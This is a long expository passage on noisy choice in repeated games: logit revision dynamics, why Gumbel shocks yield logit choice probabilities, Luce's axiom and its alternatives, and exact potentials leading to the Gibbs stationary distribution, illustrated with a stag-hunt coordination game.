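# Gumbel choice shocks, logit revision and the Gibbs distribution in potential games

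## Noisy choices, repeated games and Markov chains

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where each person's outcome depends on what the others do. Much of it concerns people who always choose the option that is best for them. In models of noisy choice, people usually choose the better option, sometimes a slightly worse one, and occasionally a much worse one. This section is about the long-run joint behaviour of a group of such people who play the same game repeatedly, each occasionally reconsidering her action in light of what the others are doing.

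A group of players who sometimes make mistakes never settles permanently on one combination of actions, because others may react to each mistake. At most, we can predict how often the group plays each combination over a long period. For Gumbel shocks in potential games, these probabilities follow the Gibbs distribution, a one-line formula that economists took from nineteenth-century physics.

### The coordination game

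A game consists of a finite list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for that player. John Nash gave essentially this definition in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), where he called the actions pure strategies. An action profile lists every player's current action.

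One small example will serve throughout. Two players each choose A or B. The table gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Two hunters who go after the stag together (A) eat well, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hunter can catch hares (B) without a partner, and catches more when the other hunter goes after the stag, so a lone B player gets 4 instead of 3.

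A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' current actions. Against A, playing A yields 5 and playing B yields 4, so A is the best response. Against B, playing B yields 3 and playing A yields 0, so B is the best response. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Both (A,A) and (B,B) are therefore Nash equilibria. The profiles (A,B) and (B,A) are not, because either player would gain by switching alone.

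So there are two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and best response alone does not determine which one the players will reach. (A,A) gives both players more, but (B,B) is safer. Suppose a player believes that the other will choose A with probability p. Her expected payoff is 5p from A and 4p + 3(1 − p) from B, so A is worth choosing only if p is at least 3/4. If she thinks the other is tossing a fair coin, A is worth 2.5 to her and B is worth 3.5. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call the equilibrium that wins this coin-toss comparison risk-dominant, and here it is (B,B).

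This kind of indeterminacy is common. In *Population Games*, a survey of models in which large groups revise their actions over time, the economist Lawrence Blume (1995) remarked that most interesting games have an embarrassingly large set of equilibria even after theorists apply their favourite refinements. Blume instead looked at how people adjust to one another, an idea he traced to Nash's doctoral thesis. Nash argued that participants need not know the whole game or reason their way through it, as long as they learn from experience which actions do well. He added that one could then expect only "some sort of approximate equilibrium", since people's information, and their use of it, would be imperfect.

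### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a natural model for such a process. It moves at random among a set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here the states are the action profiles, so the coordination game has four states. P(x,y) is the probability that a chain at x will be at y one step later.

Without noise, at each step one of the two players, chosen with equal probability, moves to her best response. From (A,B), if player 1 is chosen, she switches to B to match player 2, and play reaches (B,B). If player 2 is chosen, he switches to A, and play reaches (A,A). Both are equilibria, where neither player has a reason to move, so the first draw determines where play stays.

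A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other state, in some number of steps, with positive probability. The noise-free chain is not irreducible, since no path leads from (A,A) to (B,B). More generally, Blume showed that best-response revision without noise is never irreducible in a game with two or more strict equilibria, meaning equilibria in which every player would lose by switching alone.

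A second condition is aperiodicity, which means that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. Suppose that the selected player always switched, whatever the payoffs. The chain would be irreducible, but it would alternate between matched and mismatched profiles, so the probability of finding it at (A,A) would be zero at every second step. An irreducible chain is aperiodic if there is at least one state where it can stay for a step.

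A stationary distribution is a probability distribution π over the states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged:

π(y) = Σₓ π(x) P(x,y) for every state y.

The noise-free chain has infinitely many stationary distributions. One puts all the probability on (A,A), another puts it all on (B,B), and every mixture of the two is also stationary. By a standard theorem, stated here without proof, a finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic has exactly one stationary distribution, and the probabilities of the states converge to it from any starting state. The stationary probability of each state is also the share of time the chain spends there over a long run.

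Suppose, for example, that the selected player chooses her best response with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1, regardless of what is at stake. From (A,A), the chain stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to each mismatched profile with probability 0.05. The same holds from (B,B). From a mismatched profile, it stays put with probability 0.1 and moves to (A,A) or (B,B) with probability 0.45 each. The stationary distribution puts 0.45 on (A,A), 0.45 on (B,B) and 0.05 on each mismatched profile. Under this distribution, a revision leaves the probability of (A,A) at 0.45, since 0.45 × 0.9 comes from (A,A) itself and 0.05 × 0.45 from each of the two mismatched profiles. If the players start at (A,A), the gap between the probabilities of (A,A) and (B,B) shrinks by a tenth with each revision and is about half a percentage point after 50 revisions.

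That even split is somewhat unsatisfying because the rule makes mistakes equally common at (A,A) and (B,B), even though a mistake lowers the player's payoff by 1 at (A,A) and by 3 at (B,B). Blume calls rules with a fixed error rate the mistakes model. With two players, these rules favour neither equilibrium, but in large populations they favour the one that takes more mistakes to upset.

### One revision step

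When a random shock is added to the payoff of each action before a player chooses, mistakes that lose a lot of payoff are rarer than mistakes that lose little. At each step, one player is selected uniformly at random. She sees the other players' current actions and draws a new shock for each of her own actions. She adds each shock to the payoff that action would bring against the others' current actions, then takes the action with the highest total. Everyone else keeps their current action. The next step uses new shocks and may select the same player again.

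In the coordination game, a player who faces A gets 5 plus a shock from playing A and 4 plus another shock from playing B, so she plays B only if B's shock exceeds A's by more than 1. A player who faces B mistakenly plays A only if A's shock exceeds B's by more than 3. For any ordinary distribution of shocks, the second event is less likely, so play tends to leave (B,B) less often than (A,A).

This description makes some strong assumptions. Players are myopic, responding to the present payoff without considering how others will react later. They keep their last choice until their next revision, and only one player revises at a time. Blume makes this last assumption less artificial by giving each player a private alarm clock that rings at random moments, with exponentially distributed waiting times. Players reconsider only when their own clock rings, and two clocks ring at the same instant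 with probability zero.

Economists have interpreted the shocks as deliberate experimentation, shifting tastes, or a stand-in for limits on reasoning that the model leaves out. In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, the computer scientists Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) emphasize limited knowledge, with players who have only an approximate view of the state of the system or cannot work out their best choice. The mathematics is the same under each interpretation, but the plausibility of a particular distribution of shocks depends on which one is used.

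In any finite game, if the selected player chooses every action with positive probability, the revision process is irreducible and aperiodic, as the convergence theorem requires. Auletta and colleagues give a short argument. Any profile can be reached from any other if the players switch to their new actions one at a time. With n players this takes at most n steps, each with positive probability, so the chain is irreducible. It is aperiodic because the selected player may choose her current action again, which leaves the profile unchanged. Noisy revision therefore has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on where play began.

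The group keeps moving between profiles rather than converging on one. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, stressed this about a large population playing a coordination game with a little persistent noise. The share of people playing the less favoured action exceeds any given level below 100% infinitely often. As the noise shrinks, the population spends relatively more of its time near the favoured equilibrium, but it never settles there.

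### The Gibbs distribution

Even when a unique stationary distribution is known to exist, finding it generally requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per action profile. Twenty players with two actions each already have more than a million profiles. The result discussed here replaces that system with a formula.

The formula comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the behaviour of its particles. Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs found that a system at a fixed temperature occupies each of its configurations with a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. Low-energy configurations are the most likely, increasingly so as the system cools. In the Ising model of magnetism, for example, each point of a grid holds a small magnet that points up or down, and every neighbouring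 pair that disagrees adds to the energy. The magnets can also represent people who each want to match their neighbours. In *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, Konno and Ioannides (2018) trace the use of such models in economics back to Hans Föllmer in 1974. They credit Blume with recognising that Gibbs distributions can be interpreted in terms of logit choice, the rule under which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff).

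For games, the Gibbs distribution gives each action profile x the probability

π(x) = exp(βΦ(x)) / Z.

The potential Φ assigns a number to every profile, and Z, the sum of exp(βΦ) over all profiles, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β ≥ 0 is the precision of choice, and 1/β is the noise level. Only differences in potential affect the probabilities. A profile whose potential is 2 higher than another's is exp(2β) times as likely, which is about 7 times at β = 1 and about 400 times at β = 3. At β = 0 all profiles are equally likely. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) also describes the Gibbs distribution as the one that maximises average potential plus 1/β times entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over profiles.

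If players revise one at a time and their shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, a bell curve with a long right tail, each revision follows the logit rule. If the game also has an exact potential, a single function Φ that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action, then the process has the Gibbs distribution exp(βΦ(x))/Z as its unique stationary distribution.

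### Signs and names

The plus sign in exp(βΦ) makes higher potential more probable, which suits a theory where people seek payoffs. Physicists write a minus because their systems favour low energy. Some game theorists do too, as in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012), which has exp(−βΦ). Auletta and colleagues use both signs in one paper. They state the general formula with a plus, but in their example of three players sharing congested facilities, the potential adds up costs, and the best profile, with a potential of 6, has weight exp(−6β). The choice of sign is only a convention, but anyone who carries a formula from one paper to another without checking it will confuse the likely profiles with the unlikely ones. This report always uses a plus. Blume's papers divide by the noise level where others multiply by β.

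The process has several names. Logit dynamics, the name used here, is common in computer science. Blume introduced the choice rule in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) and calls it log-linear, because the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities is linear in the payoff difference. Engineers therefore call the process log-linear learning, although the agents keep no record of the past. In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026), for instance, a randomly selected agent observes its neighbours' last actions and draws a new action by the logit rule.

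Physicists know the process as Glauber dynamics and statisticians know it as the Gibbs sampler, but both of these begin with a distribution to sample from. They pick one component of the system at random and redraw it from that distribution with all the other components held fixed. Logit dynamics begins with payoffs, and its stationary distribution has to be worked out. Auletta and colleagues show that in a game with an exact potential the two methods yield the same Markov chain, provided that Glauber dynamics targets the Gibbs distribution. In other games the chains generally differ, even if Glauber dynamics targets the stationary distribution of the logit process.

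## How Gumbel shocks produce logit choice probabilities

At each revision, the probability that the selected player takes an action is the probability that the action's payoff plus its shock exceeds the same sum for every other action. With three or more actions, most shock distributions give no simple formula for this probability, but the Gumbel distribution does, and the proof is short.

### The Gumbel distribution

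A Gumbel shock with precision β falls at or below x with probability

F(x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

The density of a Gumbel shock peaks at zero. Its mean is γ/β, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and its variance is π²/(6β²). The standard deviation is therefore about 1.28/β, so a more precise player, with a higher β, receives smaller shocks. The upper tail is much heavier than the lower one. At β = 1, a shock exceeds 3 about once in 20 draws but falls below −3 only about twice in a billion.

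The shocks' nonzero mean does not affect behaviour, because it raises every total by the same amount and so does not change which one is largest.

The Gumbel distribution is named after Emil Julius Gumbel, a statistician who studied extremes such as the highest flood in a year. It arises as a limit of the distribution of the largest of many independent draws. Suppose each of k light bulbs independently lasts longer than t years with probability exp(−t). All k bulbs have failed by time log k + x with probability (1 − exp(−x)/k)^k. As k grows, this approaches exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel distribution function with β = 1. The largest of many normal draws has the same limit after suitable rescaling.

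This would be a good reason to expect Gumbel shocks if a shock were the largest of many small influences on a payoff, but it seems more natural to treat a shock as their sum, which would make it roughly normal. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification for the extreme value assumption. Its main attraction is that it yields the logit formula.

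### A race between clocks

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and proves it by replacing the shocks with random waiting times. An exponential clock with rate λ is still silent at time t with probability exp(−λt), so a clock with a higher rate rings earlier on average. In the proof, every action has its own clock, and the action with the largest total is the one whose clock rings first.

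Let E be the ringing time of a clock with rate 1. Then −(1/β) log E is a Gumbel shock with precision β, because

P(−(1/β) log E ≤ x) = P(E ≥ exp(−βx)) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

So we can write the shock to action a as −(1/β) log E(a), with a separate, independent clock for each action. If u(a) is the payoff of a against the others' current actions, then its total is

u(a) − (1/β) log E(a) = −(1/β) log T(a), where T(a) = E(a) exp(−βu(a)).

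Multiplying the ringing time E(a) by exp(−βu(a)) changes only the clock's rate. The product T(a) exceeds t when E(a) exceeds t exp(βu(a)), which happens with probability exp(−t exp(βu(a))), so T(a) is the ringing time of a clock with rate λ(a) = exp(βu(a)). Because −(1/β) log T(a) falls as T(a) rises, the action whose clock rings first has the largest total.

It remains to find the probability that clock a wins. It rings at time t with density λ(a) exp(−λ(a)t), and every other clock b is still silent at that moment with probability exp(−λ(b)t). The clocks are independent, so we multiply these terms and integrate over all possible times:

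P(a) = ∫₀^∞ λ(a) exp(−t Σ_b λ(b)) dt = λ(a) / Σ_b λ(b).

Substituting the rates gives the logit rule:

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ_b exp(βu(b)).

These clocks are a device for comparing actions within one choice. They are unrelated to the clocks in Blume's model, which determine who revises next. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, derives the same formula directly by integrating over the value of the winning shock.

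Computer scientists use the same fact to generate random samples. In *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick*, Balog, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2017) describe how to draw from a Gibbs distribution by adding an independent Gumbel shock to the potential of every configuration and choosing the configuration with the largest total. They note that this can take a lot of computation because there may be an enormous number of configurations. A player in logit dynamics needs only one shock for each of her own actions.

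### Worked examples and log-odds

In the coordination game at β = 1, a player who faces A has clock rates of exp(5) ≈ 148.4 for A and exp(4) ≈ 54.6 for B. She therefore plays A with probability 148.4/203.0 ≈ 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. If she faces B, her payoffs are 0 from A and 3 from B, and she mistakenly plays A with probability 0.047.

If three actions have payoffs 2, 1 and 0, again at β = 1, the rates are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The choice probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

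The log-odds between two actions are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Under the logit rule the denominator cancels, leaving

log(P(a)/P(b)) = β(u(a) − u(b)).

In the three-action example, each step down in payoff divides the probability by e ≈ 2.718. Adding 100 to every payoff would not change the probabilities. Multiplying every payoff by 10 would have the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so a value of β means little unless we know the units of the payoffs.

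The two-action case also gives the distribution of the difference between two shocks. A player chooses action 1 over action 2 when the shock to 2 exceeds the shock to 1 by less than d = u(1) − u(2). The logit rule gives the probability of this event for every d:

P(shock 2 − shock 1 ≤ d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

The difference between two independent and identically distributed Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal but has somewhat heavier tails. Each shock is skewed to the right, but the skew cancels when we subtract one from the other.

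The log-odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available. If the player with payoffs 2, 1 and 0 loses the action with payoff 0, she chooses the other two with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, and their ratio stays at 2.718. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom about choice in general. Luce's choice axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to be the same in every menu that contains both.

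Luce proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when we can give each option a positive weight such that its probability in any menu is its weight divided by the menu's total weight. The weights are unique up to multiplication by a common constant. The logit rule is the case where the weights are exp(βu), so Luce had reached the same formula without mentioning shocks.

### The log-sum-exp formula

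The clocks also show how large the winning total is. The first of several independent exponential clocks rings at a time that is itself exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates. Taking −(1/β) log of this time, we find that the largest total has a Gumbel distribution with precision β, shifted up by (1/β) log Σ exp(βu). Its mean is

(1/β) log Σ_b exp(βu(b)) + 0.577/β.

Apart from the constant, this is the log-sum-exp of the payoffs, or log-sum for short. It is at least the highest payoff and exceeds it by at most (log k)/β, where k is the number of actions, so it approaches the highest payoff as β grows. Its slope with respect to u(a) is P(a), so a small increase in an action's payoff raises the expected maximum in proportion to how often the player chooses that action.

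For payoffs 5 and 4 at β = 1, the log-sum is 5.313 and the expected largest total is 5.890. This average is the same whichever action the player chooses, because the time of the first alarm is independent of which clock rings first. The shock to the chosen action therefore averages 0.890 when the player chooses the action worth 5 and 1.890 when the player chooses the action worth 4.

If the shocks are real benefits that an outside observer cannot see, people who choose the apparently worse action are no worse off. Economists who study consumers often make this assumption. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* give expected consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers get from a range of products, as the log-sum divided by the value of an extra unit of income, plus a constant.

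### Shared shocks, and the red bus and the blue bus

The proof requires the shocks to be independent across actions because it multiplies the probabilities that the other clocks have not yet rung. Independence means that a high shock to one action gives no information about the shocks to the others.

A shock that affects all actions equally, such as a bad mood that lowers every total by 10, doesn't change their ranking. Yellott concluded more generally that adding the same random amount to all the shocks leaves every choice probability unchanged, even though it makes the shocks correlated and usually no longer Gumbel. So nobody can recover the distribution of the shocks from choices alone without first assuming that the shocks are independent.

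The logit rule generally fails when some actions share a shock and others do not. Matějka and McKay recount the standard example, which goes back to Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce's axiom. A commuter is indifferent between a red bus and a train, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one, and the commuter does not care about colour. Luce's axiom keeps the ratio between the red bus and the train at one to one, and the same ratio applies to the blue bus, so each option gets 1/3. It would be more sensible for the train to keep 1/2 and for each bus to get 1/4.

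With independent shocks, the commuter draws a separate shock for each bus, so bus travel has two chances to beat the train. But most reasons for disliking the bus on a given day, such as traffic or a crowded stop, apply to both colours. If the two buses always share one shock, bus travel has only one chance, and the probability of choosing the train stays at one half.

Partially shared shocks give results in between. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) attributes the usual treatment, nested logit, to Daniel McFadden, who derived it in 1978 from a family of extreme-value distributions that allow correlation. In the bus example, nested logit gives the two buses together a weight of 2^τ and the train a weight of 1, where τ = 1 means the shocks are independent and τ close to 0 means they are nearly identical. At τ = 1/2, the train gets 41% and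 each bus 29%. The ratio between the train and the red bus has then risen from 1 to about 1.4, which violates Luce's axiom.

The same problem can arise in a game when a modeller lists what is essentially one action twice. Suppose hunters can hunt the stag with the spear in either hand, and the choice of hand doesn't affect payoffs. If the modeller treats these as two actions with independent shocks, the probability of hunting the stag at β = 1 rises from 0.731 to 0.845 against a stag hunter, and from 0.047 to 0.091 against a hare hunter. Logit predictions therefore depend on how finely the modeller divides up the actions, even when the division doesn't affect best responses.

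### Which other shocks give logit

L. L. Thurstone introduced shocks to psychology in 1927, when he described a person comparing two stimuli as comparing two noisy impressions. He assumed normal noise but said another distribution might fit better. Yellott considered all models in which each option has a fixed value plus a shock, the shocks are drawn independently from one distribution, and the difference between two shocks has a distribution function that is continuous and strictly increasing on the whole real line. He asked which of these models allow exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom.

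For choices between two options, only the difference between the shocks matters. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that a model agrees with Luce's axiom on all pairs if and only if this difference is logistic. Gumbel shocks have a logistic difference, but so do some others. The simplest example is the mirror image of the Gumbel, with its long tail on the left. Reversing the signs of both shocks only reverses the sign of their difference, and the logistic distribution is symmetric around zero, so it stays the same. Some distributions that are neither Gumbel nor its mirror image also give a logistic difference. Yellott cited one from a 1964 paper by R. G. Laha. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott thought no one would ever be tempted to use it in a theory of choice.

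These alternatives fail to match the logit probabilities when there are three options. Yellott proved that a model of this kind agrees with Luce's axiom on every menu drawn from three or more options if and only if the shocks are Gumbel, with any location and scale. For example, mirror-image shocks at β = 1 match logit exactly on every pair, but for payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 they give probabilities of 0.702, 0.245 and 0.053, while logit gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

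Choices among three options are more informative than choices between two because they depend on two differences between shocks at once. A player chooses option 1 when shock 2 minus shock 1 and shock 3 minus shock 1 are both small enough, so these choices reveal the joint distribution of the two differences. Yellott showed that this joint distribution determines the distribution of a single shock, apart from a constant shift, as long as the Fourier transform of the single shock's distribution is never zero. The Gumbel distribution meets this condition.

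Yellott at first left open whether two different non-Gumbel distributions could give the same choice probabilities on all menus of three. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* reports that he found such pairs in 1978, and proves that for any n there are two different types of shock that give the same choice probabilities with n options but not with n + 1. Neither result affects the theorem about Gumbel shocks.

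When every player has only two actions, Gumbel shocks are sufficient for logit choice but not necessary. Any independent shocks whose difference is logistic would produce the same behaviour in the coordination game. With three or more actions, Gumbel shocks are the only independent, identically distributed shocks that give the logit formula at all payoffs. Normal shocks fail even with two actions, because the difference between two normal shocks is normal, not logistic.

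The Gumbel distribution's asymmetry also explains an oddity that Luce noticed in 1959. Suppose a person with Gumbel shocks names the worst of three options by picking the smallest total of payoff and shock. This is the same as reversing all the signs and picking the largest total, but the shocks are then mirror images of Gumbel shocks, so her choices cannot follow the logit rule. With payoffs 2, 1 and 0, she names the option worth 0 as worst with probability 0.702, while a logit rule with reversed payoffs would give 0.665. Yellott pointed out that the logit rule applies to both best and worst choices if she names the worst by reversing only the payoffs, then adding Gumbel shocks and picking the largest total.

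### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott also found a weaker assumption that leads to the Gumbel distribution. If a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same when there are ten identical servings of each. Yellott called this property invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set. Luce's axiom implies it, since multiplying every weight by ten changes no ratio, but the property alone does not imply Luce's axiom.

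Combined with independent, identical shocks, however, it does. With k copies of each drink, coffee competes through the best of its k shocks, and so do tea and milk. The best of k independent shocks has distribution function F(x)^k. Yellott showed that the choice probabilities stay the same for all values and all k only if taking the best of k shocks merely shifts the distribution, so that F(x)^k = F(x + b) for some constant b that depends on k. The Gumbel has this property, because

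exp(−exp(−βx))^k = exp(−k exp(−βx)) = F(x − (log k)/β).

All three drinks gain the same (log k)/β, so the gains cancel. No other type of distribution satisfies the equation for every k. If shocks could never exceed 1, for instance, the best coffee, tea and milk shocks would all approach 1 as the number of copies grew, and the person would almost always take the drink with the highest underlying value.

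The axiom is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the argument gives each of the ten identical cups of coffee its own independent shock. If the shocks represent how much someone feels like coffee today, all ten cups should share one shock, and the invariance then holds for any distribution. Yellott's argument for the Gumbel works best when shocks belong to individual objects, as they might if a person happened to notice one cup before another. The same doubt applies to the example of the red bus and the blue bus.

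### Logit without shocks

A player can also arrive at logit probabilities by deliberately choosing how much to randomise. Suppose that she selects probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) + (1/β)H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

The entropy H is zero when she always takes the same action and largest when she takes all actions equally often. When expected payoff plus H/β is at its maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the sum, so u(a) − (1/β) log p(a) must be the same for all actions. So log p(a) equals βu(a) plus a constant, which is the logit rule. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves this and shows that the maximum value is the log-sum. With payoffs 5 and 4 at β = 1, always taking the better action scores 5, choosing by coin toss scores 5.193, and using the logit probabilities scores 5.313.

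One reason to value entropy is that precision takes effort. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, model a decision maker who knows which outcome she wants but must make an effort to bring it about. She subtracts the disutility of this effort from her payoff. They give axioms for a particular disutility function, and the logit rule follows from it.

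For logit, the cost can be 1/β times the relative entropy between her probabilities and uniform choice. With k actions, this cost equals (log k − H(p))/β. *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost* (2026) uses this form in a model of large populations, and notes that uniform choice has zero cost. Since log k is constant, including it leaves her best probabilities unchanged but lowers the value she achieves by (log k)/β. The value then no longer always rises when a copy of an existing action is added, as the log-sum does. Mattsson and Weibull mention such a normalisation by the number of alternatives as a difference between their approach and the usual one with random shocks.

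Matějka and McKay instead put the cost on information. Their decision maker does not know the payoffs. She has a prior belief about them and may ask any questions she likes before choosing, but she pays λ for each unit by which she expects the answers to reduce the entropy of her belief. They motivate this cost by showing that it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she needs to ask. If the true payoffs are u, her best strategy leads her to choose a with probability

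P(a) = p₀(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(u(b)/λ).

The cost λ replaces the noise level 1/β. The prior weight p₀(a) is her overall probability of choosing a before she has learned anything. It depends on her prior belief and on λ, but not on the true payoffs. If swapping the actions' labels would leave her prior belief unchanged, the weights are equal and the plain logit rule follows.

In many games, including the coordination game, the actions are not alike beforehand. Suppose that learning what the other player is doing is costly, with λ = 1, and that a player initially thinks A and B equally likely. Solving Matějka and McKay's conditions for this case gives A a weight of 0.235 and B a weight of 0.765. She then plays A with probability 0.46 against an A player and 0.015 against a B player, compared with 0.73 and 0.047 under plain logit. The weights have the same effect as lowering her payoff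 from A by about 1.18, whatever the other player does. In this game, costly information leads to plain logit only if she initially thinks the other player is about 66% likely to play A.

Costly information also removes the problem with the buses. If the decision maker knows in advance that two actions always have the same value, she treats them as one, so the blue bus takes riders only from the red bus. But adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in models with random shocks. Matějka and McKay describe a person who can take a safe action worth 1/2 or a risky one worth 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. She always takes the safe action without investigating. They then add a third action that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. Investigating is now worthwhile, and if she finds evidence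 of the unlikely state, she may take the risky action that she never chose before.

### Error, taste or effort

Several models lead to the same probabilities, so logit behaviour in one fixed situation does not reveal its cause. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) proves more generally that for any model with additive random shocks, including correlated ones, there is an information cost that produces the same choices. This cost is derived from the expected maximum by convex conjugation, which for Gumbel shocks turns the log-sum into an entropy cost. In *Rational Imprecision* (2016), Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher prove a similar equivalence between a person who incurs a cost to reduce her mistakes and one whose utilities fluctuate at random, as they think the brain's representation of value does.

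How well off the player is depends on what causes the randomness. With payoffs of 5 and 4 and β = 1, as before, a perfect best responder without shocks would get 5. If logit choice reflects error, the player takes the worse action 26.9% of the time and gets 4.731 on average. If it reflects hidden taste, the shocks are part of her payoff. When they are normalized to average zero for each action, she gets 5.313 on average, so the randomness makes her better off. If it reflects effort, she gets 4.731 minus a control cost of 0.111, which leaves 4.620.

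We can read logit choices as errors only if we assume that the payoffs in the model are the person's true preferences and that her errors take a specific form. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, studies a broader class of models in which an error-prone person's choices reveal both her true preferences and how likely she is to choose each option. Ke defines a measure of error-proneness, which is constant in the logit model of mistakes.

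The hidden-taste explanation fits the revision process less well, because tastes tend to last while the process needs new shocks at every revision. Under the effort interpretation, 1/β measures how burdensome it is to be accurate, and players become more accurate when the stakes rise because accuracy is then worth more to them. Researchers can sometimes tell the explanations apart by changing the available actions or what people know beforehand. For example, adding an exact duplicate of an action raises the combined share of the two copies if each gets an independent shock, but not if people are limiting how much information they process and already know that the copies are the same.

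## When a game has an exact potential

Logit choice depends on the choosing player's payoff differences, while the Gibbs distribution depends on differences in a single function Φ that all players share. To connect the two, Φ must reproduce every player's payoff differences.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied such functions in 1996. An exact potential is a function Φ of the action profile such that, for every player i, any two of her actions a and b, and any actions x₋ᵢ of the other players,

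Φ(b, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(a, x₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The definition covers only switches by one player at a time, and only the payoff of the player who switches. What her switch does to everyone else's payoffs doesn't matter.

A game has at most one exact potential, up to an added constant. If Φ and Ψ are both exact potentials of the same game, Φ − Ψ stays the same whenever a single player switches. Players can get from any profile to any other by switching one at a time, so Φ − Ψ is the same at every profile. Adding a constant to Φ does not change the Gibbs distribution, which depends only on differences in Φ.

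### The potential of the coordination game

In the coordination game, let Φ(A,B) = 0. If player 2 switches from B to A, his payoff rises from 4 to 5, so Φ(A,A) = 1. If player 1 instead switches from A to B, her payoff rises from 0 to 3, so Φ(B,B) = 3. From (A,A), player 1 loses 1 by switching to B, so Φ(B,A) = 0.

These three switches determine the whole function, but we still have to check that the fourth is consistent with it. When player 2 switches from A to B at (B,A), his payoff rises from 0 to 3. The potential also rises from 0 to 3, so Φ is an exact potential.

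| Φ | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0 | 3 |

The potential is highest at (B,B), although both players would be better off at (A,A). At each equilibrium, the potential equals what a player would lose by switching actions while the other player does not. The coin-toss test for risk dominance compares the same two losses, since 5 + 0 exceeds 4 + 3 only if 5 − 4 exceeds 3 − 0.

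A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can raise Φ by switching alone. In a finite game, Φ reaches its maximum at some profile, so every finite game with an exact potential has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, has no such equilibrium and therefore no exact potential.

### Path independence and the four-cycle test

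Suppose the players move from one profile to another by switching one at a time, and we add up the gain each player makes by switching. If the game has an exact potential Φ, each gain equals the change in Φ, so the total is the difference in Φ between the two profiles, whatever the route. From (A,A) to (B,B), the player who switches first loses 1 and the other then gains 3, for a total of 2 in either order.

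The converse also holds. If the total gain never depends on the route, we can choose a starting profile, set Φ to zero there, and define Φ at every other profile as the total gain on any route to it. Each further switch then changes Φ by the switching player's gain, so Φ is an exact potential. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* calls payoffs with this property "conservative", by analogy with conservative vector fields.

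Checking every route would be hopeless in a large game, but Monderer and Shapley proved that loops of four switches are enough. Player i switches from a to b, player j switches from c to d, then i switches back and j switches back, while everyone else stays put. The four gains must add up to zero:

[uᵢ(b,c) − uᵢ(a,c)] + [uⱼ(b,d) − uⱼ(b,c)] + [uᵢ(a,d) − uᵢ(b,d)] + [uⱼ(a,c) − uⱼ(a,d)] = 0.

In the coordination game, starting at (A,A), the gains are −1, 3, −3 and 1.

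In *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, Luckraz (2026) proves that this is enough by reordering the steps of a route. Swapping two consecutive steps by different players changes only the profile between them, and by the four-cycle condition the total stays the same. Repeated swaps can put all of player 1's steps first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Each player's steps can then be replaced by a single step, because her gain from a to b plus her gain from b to c equals her gain from a to c when nobody else moves. Every route therefore has the same total as the one where each player in turn goes straight to her final action.

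Rearranging the four-cycle equation shows what it demands of the players:

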